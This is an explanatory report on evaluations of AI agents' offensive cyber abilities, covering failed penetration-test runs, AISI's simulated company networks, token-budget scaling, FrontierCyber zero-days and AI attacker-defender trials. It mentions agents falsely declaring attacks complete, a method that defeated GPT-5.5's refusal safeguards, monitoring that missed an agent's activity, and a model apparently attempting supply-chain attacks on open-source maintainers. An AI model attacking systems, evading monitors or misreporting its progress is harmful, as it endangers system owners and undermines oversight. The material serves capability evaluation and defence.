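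In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had used a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

P(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k = 1. If k is lower, the rate falls during the task, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The best-fitting k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference is large for tasks much longer than the 50% horizon.

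| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times as long | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a curve like METR's cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task, because some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and three hours on the other half. It would complete 46% of one-hour tasks and 32% of two-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, 46% at one hour would seem to predict only 21% at two hours. The failure rate therefore appears to fall even though it is constant on each task. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 essay.

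Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether a model's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task offer as many chances to fail as one run of a two-hour task, so a model should succeed in both short runs about as often as it succeeds in the long one. If the rate falls during a task, the model should succeed in the long run more often. Zhao compared these success rates in METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data sets, the failure rate seemed to rise. In the newer set, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take.

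Zhao's test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task, only longer, which METR's data cannot confirm. If long tasks are simply harder, the failure rate will seem to rise even when the agent isn't getting worse as it works. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length above that range. This is another reason to doubt that each extra minute adds the same difficulty. The half-life is therefore a rough guide to how quickly success falls as attacks get longer, but it doesn't show whether an agent is more likely to fail at the thirtieth step than at the third.

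### What goes wrong in failed attacks

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 200 failed attempts by five AI systems for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The AI systems ran on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge, including badly formed commands, and 58% to poor planning or losing track of the attack.

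Better tools would have fixed 68% of the failures on web tasks of one to three steps, but only 21% on a simulated Windows network where an attack took five to ten steps. Two people classified each failure by reading its record, so the percentages depend on their judgement of what went wrong first.

Losing track of earlier findings was the most common planning problem, at 18% of all failures. An agent might find a password while exploring the network, then fail to use it when it reaches the machine that the password opens. This can happen when the text of a long attack no longer fits in the context window, or when the important line is surrounded by thousands of others.

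In another 16% of failures, the agent pursued a dead end because it chose a line of attack before exploring properly, and it missed an easier one. In 12% of cases, it kept exploring and never attacked. *MazeRunner* (2026), a paper on a system for automated penetration testing, lists a related failure in which the agent finds the right route but gives up on it too soon. To avoid these errors, an agent has to estimate which route is likely to work, rather than just being more or less persistent.

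Agents also misread the output of their tools. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) analyses failures of VulnBot, one of the five systems that Deng and colleagues tested. VulnBot missed important signals in long outputs. In some cases it had already gained control of a machine but treated the attempt as a failure, and the unnecessary steps that followed roughly doubled the length of the run.

VulnBot also made the opposite mistake, sometimes marking a stage as complete when it had worked out how to attack a machine but had not carried out the attack. How often this happens depends strongly on the model. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models each attacked the same target 100 times. A small open-weight model, qwen2.5-coder, declared the attack complete too early in 52 runs and GPT-4o mini did so in 21, while the Claude and Gemini models never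 did. Claude still failed in 39 runs, which the researchers attribute to interruptions in the online service rather than to the model's decisions.

Finally, agents may fail to use access they have already gained. The agents in *Autonomous Adversary* had trouble reusing the credentials of more powerful accounts after obtaining them. At the furniture maker, such an agent would have the administrator's password but keep working from the bookkeeper's account.

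### Software that carries out the model's plan

In 2025, much of the difficulty seemed to lie in turning a plan into working commands. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. When models had to write every command themselves, even the best setup, with Claude Sonnet 4, reached important data or an important machine on only 3 of 40 networks.

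The researchers examined logs from several models on a smaller set of networks. Between 47% and 90% of the agents' tasks were irrelevant to the attack, such as guessing passwords where that could not work. In a further 6–41%, the aim was right but the commands were wrong, though one passage gives the 6–41% range as a share of the relevant tasks only. When an agent did break into a machine, it often repeated the break-in every time it wanted to run a command there, instead of setting up a lasting connection. Repeating the break-in became less reliable with each machine added to the chain. The agents also kept in their context all the output they had seen. In one run this came to 54,000 tokens, including a single list of file locations more than 30,000 characters long.

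The team then built Incalmo, a layer of software between the model and the network. The model chooses from five general actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry them out. Incalmo also records what the model has found, suggests routes and maintains connections to captured machines. With this layer, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, for no more than $15 per attack.

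Success meant reaching at least one important machine or data store in at least one of five attempts. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks and reached every important target on nine. The networks had no defenders, and Incalmo used only known vulnerabilities.

The comparison measures the model together with a lot of specialist software, including ready-made exploits. When the researchers replaced the five general actions with 19 detailed ones, none of ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks in that test. Small models with the full layer did better than large models without it. An established attack program that used no language model also largely failed. In these experiments, models could choose sensible next steps if reliable software executed them and kept the records. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones make fewer mistakes in writing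 commands.

### Success at each depth in RangeBench

By August 2026 researchers could study the same problem on many more networks. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds cyber ranges automatically. The software started with 239 separate environments, each containing a publicly known vulnerability. Agents attacked each one to find out what access the attack required and provided. The software then combined the environments into chains of three, so that each break-in made the next possible.

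An agent with detailed instructions tried to complete every chain, and the researchers kept only the networks on which it succeeded. Each remaining network therefore has at least one route that works, though the selection may have removed some of the harder networks. The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, contains 1,148 networks, with 287 different attack chains in four network sizes.

The researchers tested four models, each with one attempt per network and at most an hour. They told the models which services the targets ran, which known vulnerabilities those services had and which credentials the attack would require, but not how to exploit the vulnerabilities. The table's last column shows the p^n formula's prediction for the whole chain if every break-in were as difficult as the first.

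| Model | First target | All three targets | Finished, of runs that reached the first | Prediction for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 9% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between a quarter and almost half of the runs that got in failed later. Even so, every model did better over the whole chain than the formula predicts. Kimi K3 passed the first break-in in 74% of its runs and reached the second target in 64.2%, so about 87% of the runs that passed the first break-in also passed the second and third.

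This doesn't show that attacks become easier as they go on, because the benchmark counts a refusal as a failure, and a model that refuses at the start never reaches the later targets. The model may also have been better suited to the task in the runs that passed the first target. These effects could hide a growing tendency to lose track, much as mixed difficulty can distort METR's curve. To tell whether later failures come from lost information or harder exploits, the researchers would have to start some runs at the second machine with the necessary access already in place.

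Information made a larger difference than depth. Kimi K3's success rate fell from 55.7% to 15.4% when it had only the entry address and the goal, and adding a map of the network raised it only to 20.1%. In a further set of runs, among attacks that got past the first target, Kimi K3 finished 76% with full information but only 33% with just the address and the goal. Without full information, it had to find each target and its weakness before exploiting it, so every break-in took more steps. Some of the benefit may also come from the model recognising a published vulnerability by its name.

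Adding irrelevant machines did less harm. Success fell by around 10 percentage points for each model between the smallest networks, with about 7 visible machines, and the largest, with about 50. Kimi K3's median time rose from 33 to 57 minutes, so some runs on the large networks may have failed because they reached the one-hour limit.

The four sizes of each network share the same attack chain, so the results are less precise than they would be with 1,148 independent networks. The researchers cautiously estimate that Kimi K3's true rate is between 48% and 64%. Three steps are also few compared with a full intrusion, and the test did not include the strongest American models.

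### Which failures newer models have reduced

Newer models make fewer errors with tools and commands. Deng and colleagues found that the five systems completed 27–39% of a set of web tasks with GPT-4o and 40–49% with GPT-5. The differences between the systems also shrank, probably because much of their software made up for weaknesses that GPT-5 did not have, such as a small context window.

Forgetting also seems to matter less. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of PentestGPT, a program that uses a model to plan and direct penetration tests. The older version, with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, solved one of three practice machines, while the newer one, with Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model, because the researchers also changed the software, and public solutions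 to all three machines may have been in the training data.

They also gave both versions an additional memory of what the agent had already explored, but it improved neither. With Opus 4.8, the agent never lost track of earlier findings in the way the memory was meant to prevent. In the older version's stalled runs, the agent usually had the evidence it needed but didn't turn it into a specific plan of attack, which better memory can't fix.

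Planning errors have therefore lasted longer than the others. Deng and colleagues argue that these errors come from the structure of the task and that better models alone will not remove them. When they added software that estimates how difficult each route is, planning failures fell by about half, while failures involving tools stayed the same. This is good evidence that planning was a separate problem in the models they tested, but their conclusion about future models was too strong. They wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous penetration testing remained distant, and two months later AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack on AISI's range The Last Ones. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that both newer models and larger token budgets increased the number of steps completed on that range.

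Stronger models have not eliminated the problem. Lovelace and colleagues cite a run of the newer PentestGPT on a longer target, in which the planning model kept exploring and never moved on to an attack. The record of its findings was intact, so PentestGPT's developers blamed the way it had divided the work into ever smaller tasks.

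## Attacks on simulated company networks

AISI also has models attack whole simulated networks, because a model that stalls partway through an attack can score the same on single tasks as one that completes it. Its published results cover models from a 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. GPT-4o completed fewer than two steps of a 32-step attack on average, while GPT-6.2 Astra took over a much better protected network in every run.

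### From questions to networks

In 2023 most tests of a model's cyber skills were sets of questions with graded answers. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute often had little time with a new model before its release, so it chose tests that could run automatically. It commissioned its own capture-the-flag tasks and adapted public ones.

On a cyber range, the agent has to combine the skills that those tasks test separately. A password found on one machine may be useless there but open another machine two steps later, and the agent has to work out which one. Building such a network takes considerable security expertise. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from an American security company, quotes AISI thanking the company for helping to design and build AISI's ranges.

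Researchers also have to restore the network after every attempt. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, reports that one model used the progress another had already made on the same target. On a simulated network, leftover progress like this would make the second model look better than it is.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a small company. A full attack takes 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the network as about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attacker starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, like someone who has plugged a laptop into a network socket at the company's office.

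Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. At the furniture maker, this might be the system that controls the kiln for drying timber. The attack has only seven steps, but that doesn't make it easier, because the designers decide how much work counts as one step. The attacker also passes through ordinary IT systems before reaching the machinery.

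Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built a weak path into these ranges for models to find. Researchers therefore know that the attack is possible and can count how many steps a model completes before it gets stuck. On a network without a planned path, a model might fail only because there was no way through.

The other conditions also favour the attacker. AISI did not include active defenders or the defensive software that many companies use, and it did not penalise models for actions that would set off an alarm.

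### Seven models from August 2024 to February 2026

AISI's paper on the two ranges compares seven models released over eighteen months. With 10 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before it with the same token budget.

None of the seven finished the attack. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). The step count therefore overstates how close the run came to finishing. On these estimates, an expert would need an average of 48 minutes for each of the ten remaining steps, compared with 16 minutes for each completed step.

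On Cooling Tower, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. They were still the first models to complete any of its steps reliably.

### What a larger token budget adds

AISI found that progress on the ranges was log-linear in the token budget. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps:

average steps = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

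Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the average number of steps by up to 59%. That is probably Opus 4.6's gain on The Last Ones, since it would take the model from 9.8 steps to 15.6, and AISI later reported the model's average at 100 million tokens as 16. If so, b is about 5.8 for Opus 4.6, and each doubling of the budget adds 1.7 steps. The table uses this value of b to calculate the average for other budgets.

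| Token budget | Average steps for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.8 |
| 20 million | 11.5 |
| 50 million | 13.9 |
| 100 million | 15.6 |
| 1 billion, if the trend continues | 21.4 |

Each additional step takes more tokens than the last. The first extra 1.7 steps take 10 million more tokens, but once the total has reached 50 million, another 1.7 steps take 50 million more.

An attacker can still buy that gain without much technical skill, as AISI points out. The gain is also large compared with the progress between models. In the eighteen months between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6, the average at 10 million tokens rose by 8.1 steps, or 0.45 a month. At that pace, the 5.8 steps from a tenfold budget are worth about 13 months of model development. Someone who judges the danger from small-budget tests may therefore be about a year behind what a patient attacker can do.

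AISI saw no sign of a plateau up to 100 million tokens, but it did not test every model that far. In its April 2026 chart, the curves for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stop at 10 million. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, a later version of the chart shows the curves of older models such as GPT-4o flattening early, while those of the newest models climb steeply beyond 1 million tokens. The formula therefore probably fits recent models better than old ones. It also can't hold indefinitely, because the range has only 32 steps and the last ones take the most work.

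### The first complete attacks

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, as many as the best single run in the paper on seven models. If Opus 4.6 kept improving with more tokens at the rate in the table, it would need about 1.3 billion tokens per attempt to reach the same average.

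Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three complete attacks. Its other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from the runs in which it got past the hard part and finished the attack.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is 11% to 60%. Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts, but its true rate could still be as high as 28%. Chance could therefore explain the difference in complete attacks. The rise in the average number of steps is firmer evidence that the model had improved.

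AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it had network access. The result supports that conclusion well, since an attacker who tried ten companies with networks like this one could expect to take over about three. But AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because this range had no penalty for activity that defenders would easily detect.

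Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the IT part, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial machinery.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. It completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model, including GPT-5.5, had completed Cooling Tower at that point, according to Digital Watch.

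AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. The Decoder reports that AISI sees skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. Two companies reaching a similar level at nearly the same time fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since both could also have trained their models on security work. If AISI is right, developers cannot easily prevent a model from gaining the skill by leaving attacks out of its training.

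### Why the published figures changed

In May 2026 AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development) of Mythos Preview. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10. The April figure for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, also 3 of 10, is for an earlier version.

The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also distinguishes the two versions and describes the earlier one as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability.

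The improvement at each step may have been small. A rise in the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would, by the p^n formula, double the share of attacks completed from 30% to 60%.

AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 also changed, from 2 completions in 10 attempts to 3 in the May post. AISI didn't explain the difference in that post. The Decoder, describing AISI's chart, calls the OpenAI model GPT-5.5-Cyber, so the second figure may come from another version of the model. Either way, one more completion is not enough to show an improvement.

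AISI also revised its estimate of how long a human expert would need for The Last Ones, from 14 hours in the paper on seven models to 20 in the April post. The number of steps is still 32, and the post doesn't explain the change. The gap shows how uncertain such estimates are, even when they come from the people who designed the network.

The revision matters to anyone who describes models by the length of the tasks they can complete. The same model, if it finishes the attack, can do "14-hour tasks" by one estimate and "20-hour tasks" by the other, which is 43% longer. AISI's time horizons are unaffected because AISI calculates them from its single tasks. It had only two ranges at the time and considered that too few to use.

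### Zero Energy

Once models had completed attacks on both ranges, AISI needed a harder test. RAND read AISI's report on Mythos Preview as a sign that models might soon get near-perfect scores on ranges of passive, vulnerable systems, and called for tests with active defenders. AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. It published results for the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026.

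Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for managing accounts and permissions, so an attacker who takes over an ordinary office account does not automatically get any further. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work, traffic inside the network is signed or encrypted, and the machines run endpoint protection (software that detects and blocks suspicious programs).

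AISI did not deliberately build a route to the goal into the network. It told each agent only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. At the furniture maker, this would be like gaining full control of the server that holds the designs, on a network whose owner had followed most of the usual security advice.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a computing infrastructure problem unrelated to the attack cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

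GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and is the source of the figure of about five hours in many headlines. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on The Last Ones, so the model's success did not depend on an unusually large token budget.

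The table brings the range results together, with 95% intervals calculated by the Wilson method.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o, 10 million tokens | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 1.7 of 32 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens | 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 16 of 32 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | 22 of 32 |
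| | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6–51% | – |
| | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | – |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | – |
| Cooling Tower | Most recent of the seven models | None | – | 1.2–1.4 of 7 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None | – | – |
| | GPT-5.5, first report | None | – | – |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | – |
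| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% | – |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | – |

The intervals for the two Astra models put their success rates on this network at about 75% or higher, so the change from one OpenAI model to the next was far too large to be chance. GPT-6 Astra still does not complete every long attack, and it averaged 59% on Irregular's long scenarios.

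AISI's evaluation can't establish whether the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, although Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* says it shows that they are. AISI's report compares only OpenAI models, and AISI says it has not yet tested models from other companies. The newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both earlier ranges, but those results don't show how it would do on a network without a planted route.

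AISI was surprised when the models solved the range the first time it was used. It had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The researchers who made this prediction were wrong even with access to unreleased models and years of their own test results, so other forecasts of when a model will manage a particular kind of attack deserve at least as much caution.

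AISI also described the models working in ways it had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The new range may be part of the reason, since The Last Ones offered a prepared route and models had less need to do research. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same harder test and did not succeed, so the new range alone can't explain the result.

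### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with attacks, so the results show what the models can do, not what a customer can get from them. The size of that difference depends on how well the safeguards work. Digital Watch reports that when AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards in the spring, it found a method that defeated them on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

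The network's endpoint protection worked automatically, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. A median run of 15.4 hours, or nearly two days for GPT-6 Astra, would give a security team time to find and shut out the attacker if something alerted them. Zero Energy did not test whether the models could stay undetected for that long. The NCSC therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

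AISI also turned off a group of Windows features that use virtualisation to isolate sensitive data, because they worked poorly on simulated machines. These included Credential Guard, which protects login secrets. Attackers often rely on stolen login secrets to move through a network, so turning it off may have made the task easier. The systems also lacked all security updates from September 2026 onwards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the network was at least two months behind a company that installs every update immediately, though many real companies are further behind.

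A mistake in the network's router had a more direct effect. AISI had intended the models to start outside the protected systems and to break into the outer machines first. Because of the mistake, they could reach internal services from the beginning, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models unintentionally started "from a position of assumed compromise". The runs are therefore good evidence of what the models can do from inside a hardened network but not of whether they can break into one from outside. (Mathur also calls Zero Energy "weakly defended", which is AISI's description of The Last Ones.)

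The result still has some value despite the mistake. Real networks contain errors that their owners don't know about, and AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC all missed this one. The mistake also can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failure if that model attacked the same network. But it removed a stage that AISI had meant to test, and nobody knows how many of the 23 successful runs would have completed that stage.

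Zero Energy ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations use cloud services to manage identities and security, so success on it is weak evidence about networks built around those services. It was also small, with no real users and no old, forgotten systems. A larger network would give a model more to search through, but reused passwords and unmaintained servers would also give it more openings, so such a network could be either harder or easier to attack.

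The goal was also narrow, since a run counted as a success once the model obtained proof of administrative control in the research section. An attacker with that control could probably copy or encrypt the company's research, but the models did not have to find the valuable files, get them out of the network or keep their access.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The models could probably do more than these tests showed. Help Net Security lists better scaffolds, larger budgets and a human who steers the agent as possible improvements, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The models also had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools they lacked.

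But the phrase describes the models' ability, not their chances against a real company. More tokens or a better scaffold would raise the success rate on a network like this one, while an alert security team, up-to-date software and a properly isolated internal network would lower it. AISI did not vary these conditions, so the 12 successes in 12 runs do not establish a minimum success rate for attacks on hardened networks.

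AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between the parts of Zero Energy and to test models starting from both outside and inside the network. If a model succeeds only from the inside, an attacker would still need another way in, such as the password that the bookkeeper typed into a fake page.

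## Defended networks, hardened targets and real attacks

AISI's ranges, including Zero Energy, had no security staff and ran software the researchers had set up for the test. On a real network, an attacker faces current products from large software companies, and somebody may be watching. Both conditions are hard to reproduce in a test, so there is less evidence on them than there is from passive ranges.

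### Real products without planted flaws

Irregular's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra includes FrontierCyber, a test with 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model gets a goal that Irregular can verify, with no planted flaw or prepared route. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others require only a known vulnerability in a realistic configuration.

Irregular gave the same challenges to GPT-5.6 Sol. For comparison, the table includes both models' scores on Irregular's ten long scenarios (CyScenarioBench) and 22 isolated challenges.

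| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| – Easy | 14% | 63% |
| – Medium | 15% | 30% |
| – Hard | 17% | 39% |
| – Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Isolated challenges: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated challenges: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

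Irregular's advance predictions of the FrontierCyber challenges' difficulty fit the models' results poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the three lower levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The score of zero at the Elite level is weak evidence of a firm limit on the models' ability. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, that level has only seven challenges, and a model that fails all seven could still have a true success rate of up to 35%.

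GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during the test. The most serious of the three that Irregular describes was in a widely used open-source database system. Anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could run commands on it and read its data. If the furniture maker kept its customer records in this system, the attacker might not need the bookkeeper's password.

The other two flaws gave an attacker less. One was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which separates web content from the rest of the computer, so a real attack would need a second flaw to get through it. The other let a phone app that had permission to read text messages also change or delete them.

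Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI describes as hardened, in every completed run. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened" and Zero Energy lacked some protections and recent updates.

Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and praises the company's commitment to testing in its post. The results benefit OpenAI because its new model appears both much more capable and still unable to break the best defences. Irregular doesn't say how many attempts the models had at each FrontierCyber challenge, which makes the 38% hard to compare with other tests.

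The evasion result matters most for networks with an active defender. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's scores on real products and long scenarios but barely improved at avoiding detection. It solved 20 of the 22 isolated challenges at least once, and because it never failed in the other two categories, both unsolved challenges must be evasion tasks. The 52% evasion score is rough because it comes from only some of the 22 challenges.

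### AI attackers against AI defenders

The Spanish security company Alias Robotics tested an attacking agent on several simulated networks, with and without a second agent defending them (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*). Without a defender, the attacker captured 41% to 100% of its targets, depending on the network. Against a defender, it captured 0% to 55%.

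On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the most effective defence reduced the number of flags the attacker captured from all of them to none. On a simulated company network, the defender had a smaller effect, slowing the attacker by a factor of three and cutting the number of captured machines by 45%. Some defenders had administrator access to every machine and could fix weaknesses before the attacker reached them, so these results measure preparation as well as response.

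In June, the company published a second paper, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), which describes 20 more runs. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, told to imitate one of five state-backed hacking groups. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics. In both cases, the defender had monitoring software and a 30-minute head start in a session of about six hours. One range simulated a company with about 20 machines, and the other simulated a military exercise with two organisations and about 15 machines.

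| Network | Defender | Machines captured in each of five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 4.6 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 6, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 9.8 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0.4 |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten company runs as compromises and all ten military runs as successful defences or stalemates. However, one run on each network ended with two captured machines, and they count the company run as a compromise but the military run as a defence. They justify the military classification by noting that the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended.

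The company runs are good evidence that an AI defender doesn't guarantee safety, even with a head start. The military runs are weak evidence about the defender. In earlier tests without one, an attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the whole military range, compared with 4 hours for the company range, so it might have failed in a six-hour session even with no defender. Balassone and colleagues credit the strict separation between parts of the military network for the outcome. The tests covered only two networks, so ten identical outcomes on each can't show how often AI defenders would succeed elsewhere.

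Noticing the attack early did not help much. The fastest detection took 8 minutes, and the attacker in that run still captured every machine it could. The defender never noticed the attacker in four runs in the paper's list of detection times, although the text mentions only three. The most useful step was changing the preset passwords on the network's security tools before the attack, which some defenders did. Where they didn't, the attacker used those tools itself. In eight of the ten company runs, it took over the program the defender used to manage the machines.

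The AI defenders also caused damage. One left a readable password on a machine it was trying to protect, and the attacker found it. Another locked itself out. A company that bought an AI defender would therefore be giving a second fallible agent control of its network.

None of the attackers disguised its traffic or removed its traces, though several of the groups they imitated are known for doing so. This fits the weak evasion scores in Irregular's tests, but Balassone and colleagues had not yet tried instructions that emphasise stealth.

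The June paper declares no competing interests, but the researchers have a stake in the results. Alias Robotics makes the agent software and one of the two defending models, and one co-author works for the company that supplied the ranges. The paper's claim that the small model achieved the same strategic results as Opus 4.6 deserves particular caution, because the small model lost about twice as many machines on the company network.

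### Trials on the UK government's own systems

AISI has also tested models against a copy of its own research platform, which runs on rented cloud servers. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise. The copy had the same defences and monitoring as the original but no real data. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, much as our attacker has the bookkeeper's access.

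Several models found serious flaws that AISI had not known about. One was a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. A model found it for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Because nobody had planted the chain, finding it is stronger evidence about real systems than completing an attack on The Last Ones.

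Detection in the trial also depended heavily on the quality of the monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. AISI doesn't report whether staff could have stopped the agent in time.

False alarms were a problem mainly when models only read the source code. This method was the easiest to start and produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but many described flaws that were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit, and some described deliberate decisions by AISI. It also took the most human time, because the most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. An agent that can test its ideas on a running system avoids some of this work, but a monitoring system could detect each attempt.

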